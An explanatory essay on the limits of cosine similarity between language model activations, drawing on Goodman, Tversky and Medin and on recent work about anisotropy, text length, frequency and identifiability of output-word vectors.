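# Whether similarity between language model activations shows which aspect two concepts share

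## Overall similarity and similarity in one aspect

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. The model represents each word as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and words that people consider related often have vectors that lie close together. Researchers use this closeness as evidence of what a model has learned. If the vector for "boat" lies near the vector for "ship", they conclude that the model represents the two words as similar, but they can't tell from this closeness alone how the words are similar. Two words can be similar in meaning, spelling, grammar or the situations where people use them, and a single measure of closeness may depend on any of these or on a mixture.

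"Boat" is similar to other words in several ways. It shares most of its meaning with "ship". It rhymes with "coat" and differs from it by one letter. "Water" has a different meaning and spelling, but boats and water turn up in the same situations. A researcher who finds a high similarity score between "boat" and each of these words still does not know which kind of similarity each score reflects, even if the scores are correct.

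### Vectors and cosine similarity

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It gives each token a starting vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from other tokens in the text. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation, or hidden state. It contains several hundred numbers in small models and several thousand in large ones. Because activations depend on the surrounding text, "boat" has a different activation after "gravy" than after "fishing", and both change from layer to layer.

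To compare two vectors, researchers usually start from the dot product: multiply the first number of one vector by the first number of the other, do the same for the second numbers and so on, and add up the results. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

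As a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, let "boat" be (3, 4), "ship" (4, 3), "water" (12, 5) and "coat" (5, 0). The dot product of "boat" and "ship" is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The dot product of "boat" and "water" is 56 and their lengths are 5 and 13, so their cosine is 56/(5 × 13) ≈ 0.86. The cosine of "boat" and "coat" is 15/25 = 0.60. The dot product alone would rank "water" as most similar to "boat" only because its vector is longer than the others, and dividing by the lengths removes that effect.

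The nearest neighbour of "boat" is the item with the highest score in a stated set of candidates, here "ship". If "ship" were removed, the nearest neighbour would be "water", so a claim about nearest neighbours means little without the list of candidates. The score of 0.96 also does not show that "ship" came first because of its meaning, since the two coordinates have no labels.

### Goodman's objection

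All these scores measure overall similarity, which is how alike two things are when every aspect is considered together. Similarity in one aspect is how alike they are in a single respect, such as meaning or spelling. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) gives an example from language of why the difference matters in practice. A model that forms English past tenses can succeed if it generalizes by sound (from "sing" and "sang" to "ring" and "rang"), but would probably fail if it generalized by meaning. A model of priming, in which one word speeds up recognition of a related word, must use similarity in meaning. The word "similar" alone doesn't specify which kind of similarity someone means.

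The philosopher Nelson Goodman saw a more basic problem with similarity. In his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020), he called it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". In his main argument, he examines the obvious definitions in turn. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything, because any two things share some property. If they must share all their properties, no two things are ever similar. The natural fix is to count shared properties, so that "boat" is more similar to "ship" than to "coat" if it shares more properties with "ship".

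Counting shared properties also fails to measure similarity, at least if every property is admitted. Goodman treats a property as the class of things that have it. In a world that contains only "boat", "ship" and "coat", "boat" and "ship" share two classes, the class of those two words and the class of all three. "Boat" and "coat" also share two. In a world of n things, any pair shares 2^(n−2) classes, since each of the other n − 2 things can be in or out. One pair can therefore rank as more similar than another only if some properties count for more than others.

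Goodman accepts that people weight properties by importance, but he objects that importance varies with the person and the occasion. At an airport check-in counter, a bystander may notice the shape, colour and material of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about where it is going. Which bags are alike therefore depends on who compares them and why. Goodman likens similarity to motion, which makes sense only relative to a frame of reference. But he argues that adding a frame of reference completes a statement about motion, whereas saying in what respect two things are similar makes the word "similar" superfluous. For example, saying that two words are similar in that both end in "-oat" is just saying that both end in "-oat".

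The counting argument does not apply to a cosine, because a vector does not weight every conceivable property equally. Its coordinates, and the size of the numbers in them, make some differences count more than others. A cosine therefore has a frame of reference in Goodman's sense, which training has fixed, but we lack a description of that frame. Until we have one, the claim that "the model represents these words as similar" is incomplete in much the way that Goodman describes.

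Another of his examples uses three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Every pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, every pair in a cluster of neighbouring words can have a high similarity score even if no single aspect is common to all the words.

### Tversky's contrast model

Psychologists had long represented objects as points in a space and treated dissimilarity as distance, much as researchers now do with activations. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, collected evidence that human judgments break the rules of distance, including the rule that distance is the same in both directions. When he asked 69 students which phrase they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. Two other groups, each of 77 students, rated the similarity of 21 pairs of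 countries, with each pair presented in opposite orders to the two groups. On average, they judged the less prominent country more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round. Cosine similarity cannot reproduce this asymmetry because it stays the same when the two vectors are swapped.

Distances must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from a to c can be no greater than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Tversky, borrowing an example from William James, notes that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close geographically, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. "Ship", "boat" and "coat" form the same kind of chain, since the first two words are similar in meaning and the last two in spelling. Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality, so it also constrains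 cosine similarity. If Jamaica and Cuba score 0.9, and Cuba and Russia score 0.9, then Jamaica and Russia must score at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. The constraint is weaker at more moderate scores. If both links score 0.60, the score between the ends can be as low as −0.28.

In place of distance Tversky proposed the contrast model. It describes each object as a set of features, A for object a and B for object b, and sets their similarity at

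S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A), with θ, α, β ≥ 0

A ∩ B contains the features that both objects have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a group of features is. The three constants set how much common features raise similarity and how much the distinctive features of each object lower it. When α is larger than β, similarity depends on the order in which the objects are compared, which is how the model explains the judgments about North Korea and China.

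Suppose "boat" has five features: it is a vessel, travels on water, ends in "-oat", has one syllable and is a noun. "Ship" shares all of these except the ending, which is "-ip". "Coat" shares the ending, the single syllable and being a noun, but it is a garment and something to wear. If f counts features, with θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5, the similarity of "boat" and "ship" is 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3, and that of "boat" and "coat" is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. If f counts only the ending, the similarity of "boat" and "ship" drops to −1 while that of "boat" and "coat" stays at 1, so the order reverses. Tversky likewise describes someone who judges the political similarity of countries as giving all non-political features a weight of zero.

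A feature list can be written as a vector with a 1 for every feature present and a 0 for every feature absent. The dot product of two such vectors counts the common features, and the cosine of "boat" is 4/5 = 0.8 with "ship" and 3/5 = 0.6 with "coat". When both lists are equally long, as here, the cosine equals a version of the ratio model, which Tversky discusses alongside the contrast model. In this version, similarity is twice the measure of the common features divided by the sum of the measures of the two sets. Tversky's account therefore explains quite well what a cosine does with features, once someone has specified the features.

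In one of Tversky's studies, 48 people rated the similarity of 66 pairs of vehicles, and 40 others listed the features of each vehicle. The numbers of common and distinctive features together correlated with the ratings at 0.72, and at 0.87 when Tversky took account of how many people had mentioned each feature. The lists therefore predict the ratings fairly well. This partly answers Goodman, because it suggests that people agree well enough on which features count within a limited task. But no one can work back from a rating of 14 out of 20 for two vehicles to the features that produced it.

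Two other results make it look even less promising to infer a shared aspect from overall similarity. When one group was asked which of two pairs of countries was more similar, 67 per cent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another group was asked which pair was more different, 70 per cent also chose the two Germanies. People knew more about the Germanies, so they had more common and more distinctive features to draw on, and the wording of the question determined which kind counted. Similarity judgments also depend on the other choices available. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent of subjects named Sweden as most similar to Austria and 36 per cent named Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14 per cent and Hungary rose to 60 per cent. Tversky attributes this to the third country changing the natural grouping, and with it the salience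 of the features behind the grouping.

A cosine between two stored vectors does not move when a third item joins the list. Norway might become the new nearest neighbour of Austria, but it could not reverse the order of Sweden and Hungary. (If all four names stand in one text, a model's activations for them may shift, because each activation depends on the context. That is a change in the vectors and happens before anyone takes a cosine.)

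Tversky says people extract a limited list of relevant features from all they know before they compare things, and his contrast model begins after that step. A later critique, *On the similarity of features*, argues that people pick out features by judging similarity, so nobody can define the features beforehand and apart from a context. If so, the contrast model assumes part of what it should explain.

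### How comparison helps to fix the respects

Medin and colleagues agree with Goodman that a statement of similarity needs particular respects in which the things are similar. In their view, people find many of these respects while comparing the things, and do so in regular ways that psychologists can study. The respects therefore don't always have to come from outside the comparison.

In their first experiment, 24 students saw pairs of pictures and typed in what the two had in common and how they differed. Some of the drawings were ambiguous. One, for example, could pass for an object with three prongs or with four. Some students saw it beside a picture with three clear prongs, others beside a picture with four. They mostly described the ambiguous drawing in a way that matched the picture beside it. For each set of ambiguous pictures, the students listed on average 15.75 properties in line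 with the picture they saw beside the drawing and 4.86 in line with the one they had not seen. With unambiguous drawings, they mostly listed properties that contrasted with the other picture. So the properties people see in a thing depend partly on what they compare it with. In a second experiment, with pairs of words, the common properties people listed tended to fit the standard of comparison better than the word they compared with it.

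Context also affects how similar two things seem. Medin and colleagues cite a finding by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou that people judge a snake and a raccoon much more similar in the context of pets than with no context. They also argue that overall similarity is useful in itself because it combines many properties. For example, someone who meets an unknown snake that looks like a rattlesnake in several ways has reason to be careful, even though they could infer little from any one shared property.

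This is a good reply to the claim that similarity is empty, but it helps less with activations. Medin and colleagues studied people's direct judgments and left open whether their results hold where researchers infer similarity indirectly, for instance from memory errors. A person who compares two things can reinterpret one in light of the other, and can usually say afterwards what they had in common. Medin and colleagues suggest that people asked how similar two things are in effect answer the question of how they are similar. The cosine formula takes two fixed vectors and returns a single number, without reinterpreting either vector or identifying what they have in common.

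### Why one score cannot name an aspect

The loss of information is easiest to see in the most favourable case. Suppose that every vector is a sum of parts, one for each aspect:

x = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_K

Suppose also that the parts lie in separate subspaces, that is, sets of directions, and that the subspaces stand at right angles to one another. The dot product of x and y then consists of all the products of a part of x with a part of y. Products of parts from different subspaces are zero, because the parts are at right angles. Only the products within each aspect remain:

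x · y = x₁ · y₁ + x₂ · y₂ + … + x_K · y_K

Each of these terms equals |x_k| |y_k| c_k, where c_k is the cosine of the two words within part k. Dividing by the full lengths of x and y gives

cos(x, y) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_Kc_K, where w_k = (|x_k| |y_k|) / (|x| |y|)

The overall cosine is a weighted sum of the cosines within each aspect. An aspect has a large weight when it takes up a large share of both vectors. If each aspect takes up the same share of the squared length in every word, the weights are those shares and add up to 1. If the shares differ between the two words, the weights change from pair to pair and add up to less than 1.

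Suppose a model has three parts, with the same weights for all words: 0.5 for kind, 0.3 for spelling and 0.2 for grammar. "Boat" and "ship" are close in kind, different in spelling and identical in grammar. "Boat" and "coat" have little in common in kind except that both are made by people, but they match in spelling if that part covers only the ending.

| Pair | Kind (0.5) | Spelling (0.3) | Grammar (0.2) | Overall cosine |
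|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat, ship | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.60 |
| boat, coat | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.60 |

Both pairs score exactly 0.60. More decimal places would not separate them, and neither would a larger model with the same structure.

Even when the weights are known, the overall score doesn't determine the three part scores, because many combinations give the same total. If the grammar score is known to be 1, an overall score of 0.60 is still compatible with any kind score from 0.2 to 1, as long as the spelling score makes up the difference. Very high totals are more informative. A score of 0.95 in this model would require at least 0.90 for kind, 0.83 for spelling and 0.75 for grammar, because no part can exceed 1 to offset a larger shortfall elsewhere. But such a pair is alike in every aspect, so the score still doesn't identify one in particular. In real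 models, even a very high score can be misleading, because activations tend to point in a common direction (anisotropy), which raises the cosine of unrelated words as well.

The weights also determine which words are nearest neighbours. Swapping the first two, so that spelling counts 0.5 and kind 0.3, lowers the score for "ship" to 0.44 and raises the score for "coat" to 0.76, even though the words are as similar in each aspect as before. The weights are another form of Tversky's salience function, but in a language model nobody chose them, and they can't be determined from the score.

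A researcher needs information beyond the overall score to tell which aspect two concepts share. A separate cosine for each part would distinguish the two pairs in the table, but to compute it she must know which directions belong to which aspect. She can only learn this by using words whose relations she already knows, for example from a dictionary or human ratings. Without the directions, she can compare pairs that differ in one aspect and agree in the others, and see how the score changes. In the invented model, if the spelling score rises from 0 to 1 and everything else stays the same, the total rises by 0.3.

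Real activations may not split so neatly, and whether a given model has separate subspaces for meaning and spelling has to be tested by experiment. If the parts are not at right angles, the products between different parts may not be zero. The meaning part of "boat" can then add to its score with "coat" through the spelling part of "coat", and this contribution belongs to no single aspect. Aspects can also go together in the language itself. "Boat" and "boats" are alike in both meaning and spelling, so pairs like this can't be used to tell which of the two raised the score.

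The list of aspects may also be incomplete. The invented model has no part for the situations in which words occur, so it cannot represent the link between "boat" and "water". Suppose the real vectors do have such a part, and the pair scores 0.60. A researcher who considers only kind, spelling and grammar will put spelling at 0 and grammar at 1, and must attribute the remaining 0.40 to kind. That gives a kind score of 0.8, so she will conclude that a boat is as similar in kind to water as it is to a ship.

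## Choosing the vectors and removing distortions from the score

The vector for "boat" changes with the layer and the sentence, so a researcher has to choose which version to compare, and two reasonable choices can produce different nearest neighbours. Even with well-chosen vectors, part of the similarity score may be unrelated to boats and come from a direction that nearly all activations share, how common a word is, or the length of a text. The researcher needs to remove these effects, or at least measure them, before asking which aspect the score reflects.

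### Which vectors to compare

In the lowest layers, a vector depends mostly on the token itself. That suits questions about words out of context, but it can't separate the noun "ship" from the verb in "ship it tomorrow". Later layers mix in more of the sentence. A model that predicts the next word takes the dot product of its top-layer activation with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary (the output-word vectors), and the words with the highest products are the most likely to come next. A top-layer activation for "boat" therefore reflects what may come after "boat". A full stop is likely after both "He sold the boat" and "He sold the coat", and the activations for "boat" and "coat" may be close for that reason alone.

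*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) averages scores over the middle half of the layers, while *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) uses the last layer of its main model. Scores from different layers aren't on the same scale, so it is best to choose the layer before looking at the pairs of interest and then repeat the comparison at a few other layers.

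A layer also contains more than one vector per token. The activation is a running total to which each layer adds. To work out which tokens to draw information from, the layer computes a "query" and a "key" for each token and takes dot products between them. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out that multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix, and all keys by the matching inverse, would not change the model's output. It would change the angles between queries, so we can't draw definite conclusions about what the model computes from the cosine between two queries. The multiplication doesn't change the running total, so it doesn't affect cosines between activations.

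Cain (2026) argues more broadly in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that any hidden vectors can be transformed in this way if the next weights undo the change. This is harder to do with the running total because most current language models rescale it to a standard length at the start of each layer, and stretching some directions more than others would change the result of that rescaling. Rotations are easier to undo, but they don't affect cosine similarity.

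The choice of token matters most when a word has several. "Boat" is usually one token, but a rarer word such as "catamaran" may be split into several pieces. GPT-type models process text from left to right, so only the last piece's vector can contain information about the whole word, which is a reason to use it. Averaging the pieces' vectors keeps information specific to each piece, but it makes long words behave differently from short ones, for the same reason that long texts behave differently from short texts. In BERT-type models, every token's vector can contain information from the text on both sides. For a whole sentence, researchers either average the token vectors or use the vector of a marker token placed at the start of every text.

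The simplest prompt is the bare word, which is the same for everyone and adds no other content. But in many models the first token of a text gets an unusually large activation whatever the word is, and a lone word gives no clue to its sense. A fixed sentence such as "She looked at the boat" solves both problems, but it also adds something to every vector taken from it, which raises all the scores.

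Averaging a word's activations over many natural sentences reduces the influence of any one sentence, but it blends the word's senses, such as a coat to wear and a coat of paint. Averaging also preserves what all the activations have in common, while the parts specific to each sentence partly cancel. A word averaged over 100 sentences will therefore tend to have higher similarity scores with other words than a word averaged over 5, so every word should be averaged over the same number of sentences.

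The model uses dot products to predict words, which is a reason to use them when comparing the vectors involved in that step. Cosine ignores the lengths of the vectors, which helps if the lengths vary for reasons unrelated to content but loses information if they reflect content. When all vectors have length 1, straight-line distance gives the same information as cosine, because |x − y|² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y).

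### Anisotropy and mean-centring

Anisotropy is the tendency of activations to point in a common direction. It can be pictured by treating each activation as the sum of a large vector that all words share and a smaller vector of its own. In the earlier example, "boat" (3, 4) scored 0.96 with "ship" (4, 3) and 0.60 with "coat" (5, 0). Adding (20, 20) to all three raises these scores to 0.999 and 0.991. The differences between the vectors are unchanged, but the shared part now accounts for nearly all of the score.

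Anisotropy shows up as a high average cosine between randomly chosen pairs. Mitra and Kumar say that random pairs often exceed 0.5, and cite a 2019 study by Kawin Ethayarajh that found anisotropy in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Liu and Shu measured the average cosine between random Reddit comments in three models. It was 0.924 in DeBERTa-v3-base, which was not trained to compare sentences, and 0.520 in BGE-base and 0.111 in all-mpnet-base-v2, which were. A cosine of 0.92 would therefore be ordinary in DeBERTa but unusually high in mpnet, so a raw cosine means little without the model's average for random pairs.

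The usual remedy is mean-centring, which subtracts the average of a large reference set of vectors from each vector before taking cosines. Yao and colleagues note that adding a constant to every vector then no longer affects the result, because the average shifts by the same constant.

But the result now depends on the reference set. If the set contains only "boat", "ship" and "coat", their mean is (4, 2.33), and centring changes the cosine of "boat" and "coat" from 0.60 to −0.99. Their vectors now point in almost opposite directions because the set contains nothing less similar to them. A reference set of only vehicles would also be a poor choice, because subtracting its mean removes what the vehicles have in common, which may be the aspect the researcher wants to find.

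Liu and Shu found that centring can reverse a real effect. They reanalysed 293 short stories from an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), in which some writers got an idea from an AI system and others got none. By raw pairwise cosines, stories by writers with one AI idea were 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations more alike than stories by writers with none, depending on the model. After Liu and Shu centred the vectors and rescaled them to length 1, the stories with an AI idea were 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations less alike.

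The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall mean, so subtracting it left them with short vectors. Rescaling these vectors to the same length as the others also amplified their noise. When Liu and Shu instead measured each story's squared distance from the mean of the other stories in its group, without rescaling, the original effect reappeared. The same problem can occur with words. If a word's activation lies close to the mean, the direction that remains after subtraction may be mostly accidental, but centred cosines give it the same weight as any other.

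### Dominant dimensions and word frequency

A few coordinates with very large values can outweigh all the rest in a dot product. Suppose each vector has 4,096 coordinates, one of which is always 100 while the rest are around 1 or −1. For two unrelated words, the products of the smaller coordinates roughly cancel, while the large coordinate contributes 10,000. The squared length of each vector is about 14,095, so their cosine is about 0.71. Researchers can find such coordinates by calculating how much each one contributes to the average score. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel reported them in language models in 2021 and called them rogue dimensions.

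Centring would be enough in this example, because the large coordinate never varies. If it did vary, standardising would correct for its size by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives every coordinate the same influence, including those that carry only noise, and reduces the influence of any large coordinate that the model relies on.

Standardising also fails to correct for a dominant direction that runs diagonally across many coordinates. Whitening corrects for it by rescaling the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates no longer correlate. This needs a large sample, because a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates can't be inverted if it is estimated from only 500 words. In the earlier model of kind, spelling and grammar, whitening would make the weights depend mainly on how many directions each part takes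 up. The whitened score may be better for some purposes, but it no longer reflects how much of the activation each aspect occupies.

Liu and Shu split the average score by direction. In DeBERTa, the leading direction accounted for 99.9 per cent of the average cosine between comments. This is partly arithmetic, because an average over all pairs is nearly the squared length of the mean vector, and the leading direction of uncentred vectors tends to follow that mean. The more useful finding is that the score was still distorted after centring removed that direction. The new leading direction carried 56 per cent and the next four another 29 per cent, and both followed text length closely.

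Word frequency is a separate distortion, though it can act through the same directions. Training text contains "boat" far more often than "catamaran", so training adjusts the model's representation of "boat" more often. Common and rare words may therefore end up in different regions of the space, and two rare words can be close because both are rare. Liu and Shu cite a 2022 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, who found that frequency distorts cosine similarity.

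A researcher can detect this by checking whether scores correlate with the frequencies of the two words. The safest remedy is probably to use matched controls, which means comparing the score of "boat" and "ship" with the scores of unrelated pairs that are equally common. Some concepts, however, have no suitable match. The researcher could also remove the part of the score that frequency predicts, but common words also tend to be short and to have several meanings, so this correction can remove real similarities.

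### Why longer texts score higher

To compare texts, researchers often average the activations of all tokens in each text. Mitra and Kumar show that this gives longer texts higher cosines even if the texts are unrelated. They treat each token's vector as the sum of a shared vector μ and random noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Averaging m tokens leaves μ unchanged but reduces the expected squared length of the noise from σ²d to σ²d/m.

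In many dimensions, the noise of two unrelated texts is almost at right angles, so the dot product of the two averages is about |μ|². Their squared lengths are about |μ|² + σ²d/m and |μ|² + σ²d/n, where n is the number of tokens in the second text. Dividing the dot product by the lengths, and writing ρ for σ²d/|μ|², gives

E[cos] ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

For small a, 1/√(1 + a) is close to 1 − a/2. So if ρ is small compared with both lengths,

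E[cos] ≈ 1 − ½ρ(1/m + 1/n)

With ρ = 1, two unrelated texts should score about 0.80 if each has 5 tokens and about 0.98 if each has 50, purely because of the difference in length. The longer formula gives 0.83 and 0.98.

Mitra and Kumar's comments on ρ don't fit their definition. They write that the length effect grows in proportion to anisotropy and treat ρ as the measure of anisotropy. But ρ is the strength of the noise divided by the strength of the shared vector, so strong anisotropy means a small ρ. They also recommend reducing anisotropy because this lowers ρ, when in fact it raises it. The longer formula gives these values:

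| ρ | Two single tokens | Two texts of 5 tokens | Two texts of 50 tokens | Rise from 5 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.9998 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Length affects the score most when anisotropy is moderate. When anisotropy is extreme, the score is already close to 1, and when there is almost no shared vector, length has little effect. Mitra and Kumar's check with random vectors used values that make ρ about 41. Two single tokens would then have an expected cosine of only 0.02, which is far from the strong anisotropy they assume in the derivation. Their main result, that longer texts score higher, is still sound, but ρ doesn't support their explanation of why the effect is larger in some models.

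Real tokens are also not independent, because they share a sentence and a topic. When Liu and Shu cut the same comments to different lengths, DeBERTa's average cosine was 0.904 at ten words and 0.968 at 150. If we fit ρ to the first figure, the formula correctly predicts an increase but overestimates it, giving 0.993 at 150 words.

Mitra and Kumar tested the effect on 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier researchers had found that code models represent other languages as close to Python. In four models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio of the text lengths alone explained 52 to 75 per cent of the variation in this closeness. In Mistral-7B (2023), the ratio explained 23 per cent of the variation in cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33 per cent for German. Mitra and Kumar conclude that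 Python looks central because its programs are short. But their formula implies that a shorter text should score lower with every other text, so the data show that length matters here but not that it favours Python.

Mitra and Kumar suggest centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares texts token by token instead of averaging over tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, this reduced the variation in the score explained by length and two other predictors from 72 to 13 per cent. But CKA needs matched tokens, and they matched tokens with the same spelling, which builds similarity of word form into the comparison. Their printed formula also omits the centring step. Without it, a strong shared vector would push the score towards 1, so the CKA of 0.9997 that they report between English and French is weak evidence that the model represents the two languages alike.

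### Length mistaken for a change in content

Liu and Shu describe a case in which this effect produced a false finding. In an earlier study, Liu had compared comments by left-wing and right-wing users in two political Reddit forums. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. The average cosine between their comments had also been falling, but after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, it rose 0.0081 above its trend. This made it look as if conservatives had begun to write more alike. The change among liberals was much smaller.

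Liu and Shu's new study covers 6.06 million comments from 2019 to 2025, with most tests run on a sample of 915,225. Cutting the same 20,000 comments to 10 words rather than 150 changed DeBERTa's average cosine by 0.064, eight times the reported shift. Liu and Shu then ran a placebo test in which they kept only each comment's length, replacing the comment with a random one of similar length from any group and any month. The placebo data still reproduced 81 per cent of the difference between conservatives and liberals. A simulation that drew all comments from a single pool and varied only their length reproduced 78 per cent.

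Centring did not remove the effect of text length. DeBERTa's centred scores were high for very short texts (0.337 at ten words), low at forty words (0.026) and high again at 150 (0.321). Dividing the comments into five length bands, comparing them only within each band and then averaging the results worked. The difference between the two camps fell from 3.96 standard deviations (p = 0.021) to 1.09 (p = 0.26) in DeBERTa, and was smaller still in the other two models. This method can also remove a real difference, since people may write longer comments because they have more to say.

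By contrast, answers on two technical Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites became longer after ChatGPT appeared. The raw score rose by about 1.6 standard deviations on each site, but the placebo scores rose more, by 1.90 and 2.09. Anyone relying on the raw scores alone would have concluded that answers were becoming more uniform.

The placebo test also works for words. To check a score between "boat" and "ship", a researcher can replace "ship" with random words that have the same number of tokens and a similar frequency. If the random words' scores with "boat" are just as high, the original score is not evidence of a shared aspect.

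### Identical models with opposite cosines

Removing distortions from the score assumes that a correct score exists. For output-word vectors, Nielsen and Grivas (2026) prove in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* that the model's probabilities don't determine a correct score. *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the full argument.

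A model assigns word y a probability proportional to exp(f · g(y)), where f is the top-layer activation and g(y) is the output-word vector. Adding the same vector v to every output-word vector multiplies each of these terms by exp(f · v). This factor is the same for every word, so it cancels when the model divides by the sum over all words, and the probabilities are unchanged for every input.

Adding the same vector v to every output-word vector leaves the model's predicted probabilities unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two different vectors a and b to −1 or 1. If v = −(a + b)/2, the vectors become (a − b)/2 and −(a − b)/2, and their cosine is −1. If v = −a + (b − a)/2, they become (b − a)/2 and 3(b − a)/2, and their cosine is 1. For example, if "boat" and "ship" have the output-word vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), their cosine is 0.96. Adding (−3.5, −3.5) to every word's vector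 changes these two to (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), with a cosine of −1. Adding (−2.5, −4.5) instead changes them to (0.5, −0.5) and (1.5, −1.5), with a cosine of 1.

Nielsen says the proof covers only output-word vectors, since adding a constant to the activations would usually change the probabilities. It shows that a high cosine between two of these vectors is not enough to infer that the model gives the two words similar probabilities. The proof doesn't show that such cosines are meaningless in the models people actually train, where they may well correlate with human ratings.

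Centring removes the freedom to shift the vectors, but Nielsen shows that it doesn't make the inference valid. In one of her examples with centred vectors, two words with a cosine of about 0.3 can tie as the most likely word, but two others with a cosine of 0.8 can't, because a third word between them is more likely whenever they are equally likely.

Differences between output-word vectors are more informative. The constant cancels in g("boat") − g("coat"), and the dot product of this difference with the activation is the logarithm of how many times more likely "boat" is than "coat". Its sign shows which of the two the model ranks higher. If the differences "boat" minus "coat" and "ship" minus "coat" point in almost the same direction, most contexts that make "boat" more likely than "coat" will also make "ship" more likely than "coat". Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between all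 such differences determine which rankings of words the model can produce. A vocabulary of 32,000 words has about 512 million differences, which is too many to compare them all, but a researcher can compare a few that matter for her question.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, had already described a wider range of changes to the vectors that leave the model's probabilities the same. If every output-word vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and every top-layer activation by the inverse of A's transpose, the dot products that determine the probabilities stay the same, but the angles within each set can change. This affects top-layer activations too, even though the constant shift doesn't apply to them. Because the training objective depends only on the probabilities, it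 gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product to any other measure.

Park and colleagues propose choosing a similarity measure based on which pairs of concepts are causally separable, meaning that each concept can vary freely while the other stays the same. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French with male or female. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't be changed to both languages at once. Their measure is a causal inner product, a generalized dot product xᵀMy with the matrix M chosen so that the directions of any two separable concepts are at right angles.

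Finding M directly would take an enormous number of known concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept says little about the value of a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man. The measure they arrive at amounts to whitening the output-word vectors. *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the formula as

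g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

where γ(y) is the output-word vector of y, E[γ] the average over the vocabulary and Cov(γ) the covariance matrix. This measure gives the same result for all the equivalent models. If C is the covariance matrix, and δ and δ′ are two differences between words, then multiplying by A changes C to ACAᵀ, and

(Aδ)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(Aδ′) = δᵀC⁻¹δ′

It therefore meets the requirement from identifiability theory that a measure of similarity should not change when the model's outputs stay the same. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues adopt this requirement in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* Park and colleagues also report experiments with LLaMA-2 (2023) as evidence that their measure reflects the structure of meaning.

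With this measure, separable concepts no longer add to each other's scores, which helps when looking for a shared aspect. But the choice of measure produces the right angles between those concepts, so finding them is evidence about the model only if the test uses concepts whose separation the method did not guarantee. The whitening also counts every vocabulary item equally, including rare word fragments. The cosine between two whole words still combines all their aspects into a single number.

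### Distant vectors with the same information

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, tested whether vectors with high cosine similarity also contain the same information. They represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors, by the vector of the marker token at the start, and by the vector of a random token. The vectors came from BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra, four small models that read text in both directions. They compared these vectors by cosine on 1,000 English sentences, ran similar checks in five other languages, and then trained a linear probe on each kind of vector for 216 language tasks.

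In RoBERTa, the averages and marker vectors were close by cosine, but the averages scored 0.667 on tasks about word forms and the marker vectors scored 0.339. In Electra, the two were nearly at right angles but had similar scores, 0.904 and 0.878. They were also nearly at right angles in DeBERTa, where their scores differed more, at 0.871 and 0.740.

Many of RoBERTa's marker-token scores are close to 0.333. If the score is an F1 averaged over both classes, a probe that always gave the same answer would get 0.333 on a balanced two-way task. These scores could mean that the marker vector lacks the information, or that the probe failed to learn from vectors that differ so little from each other.

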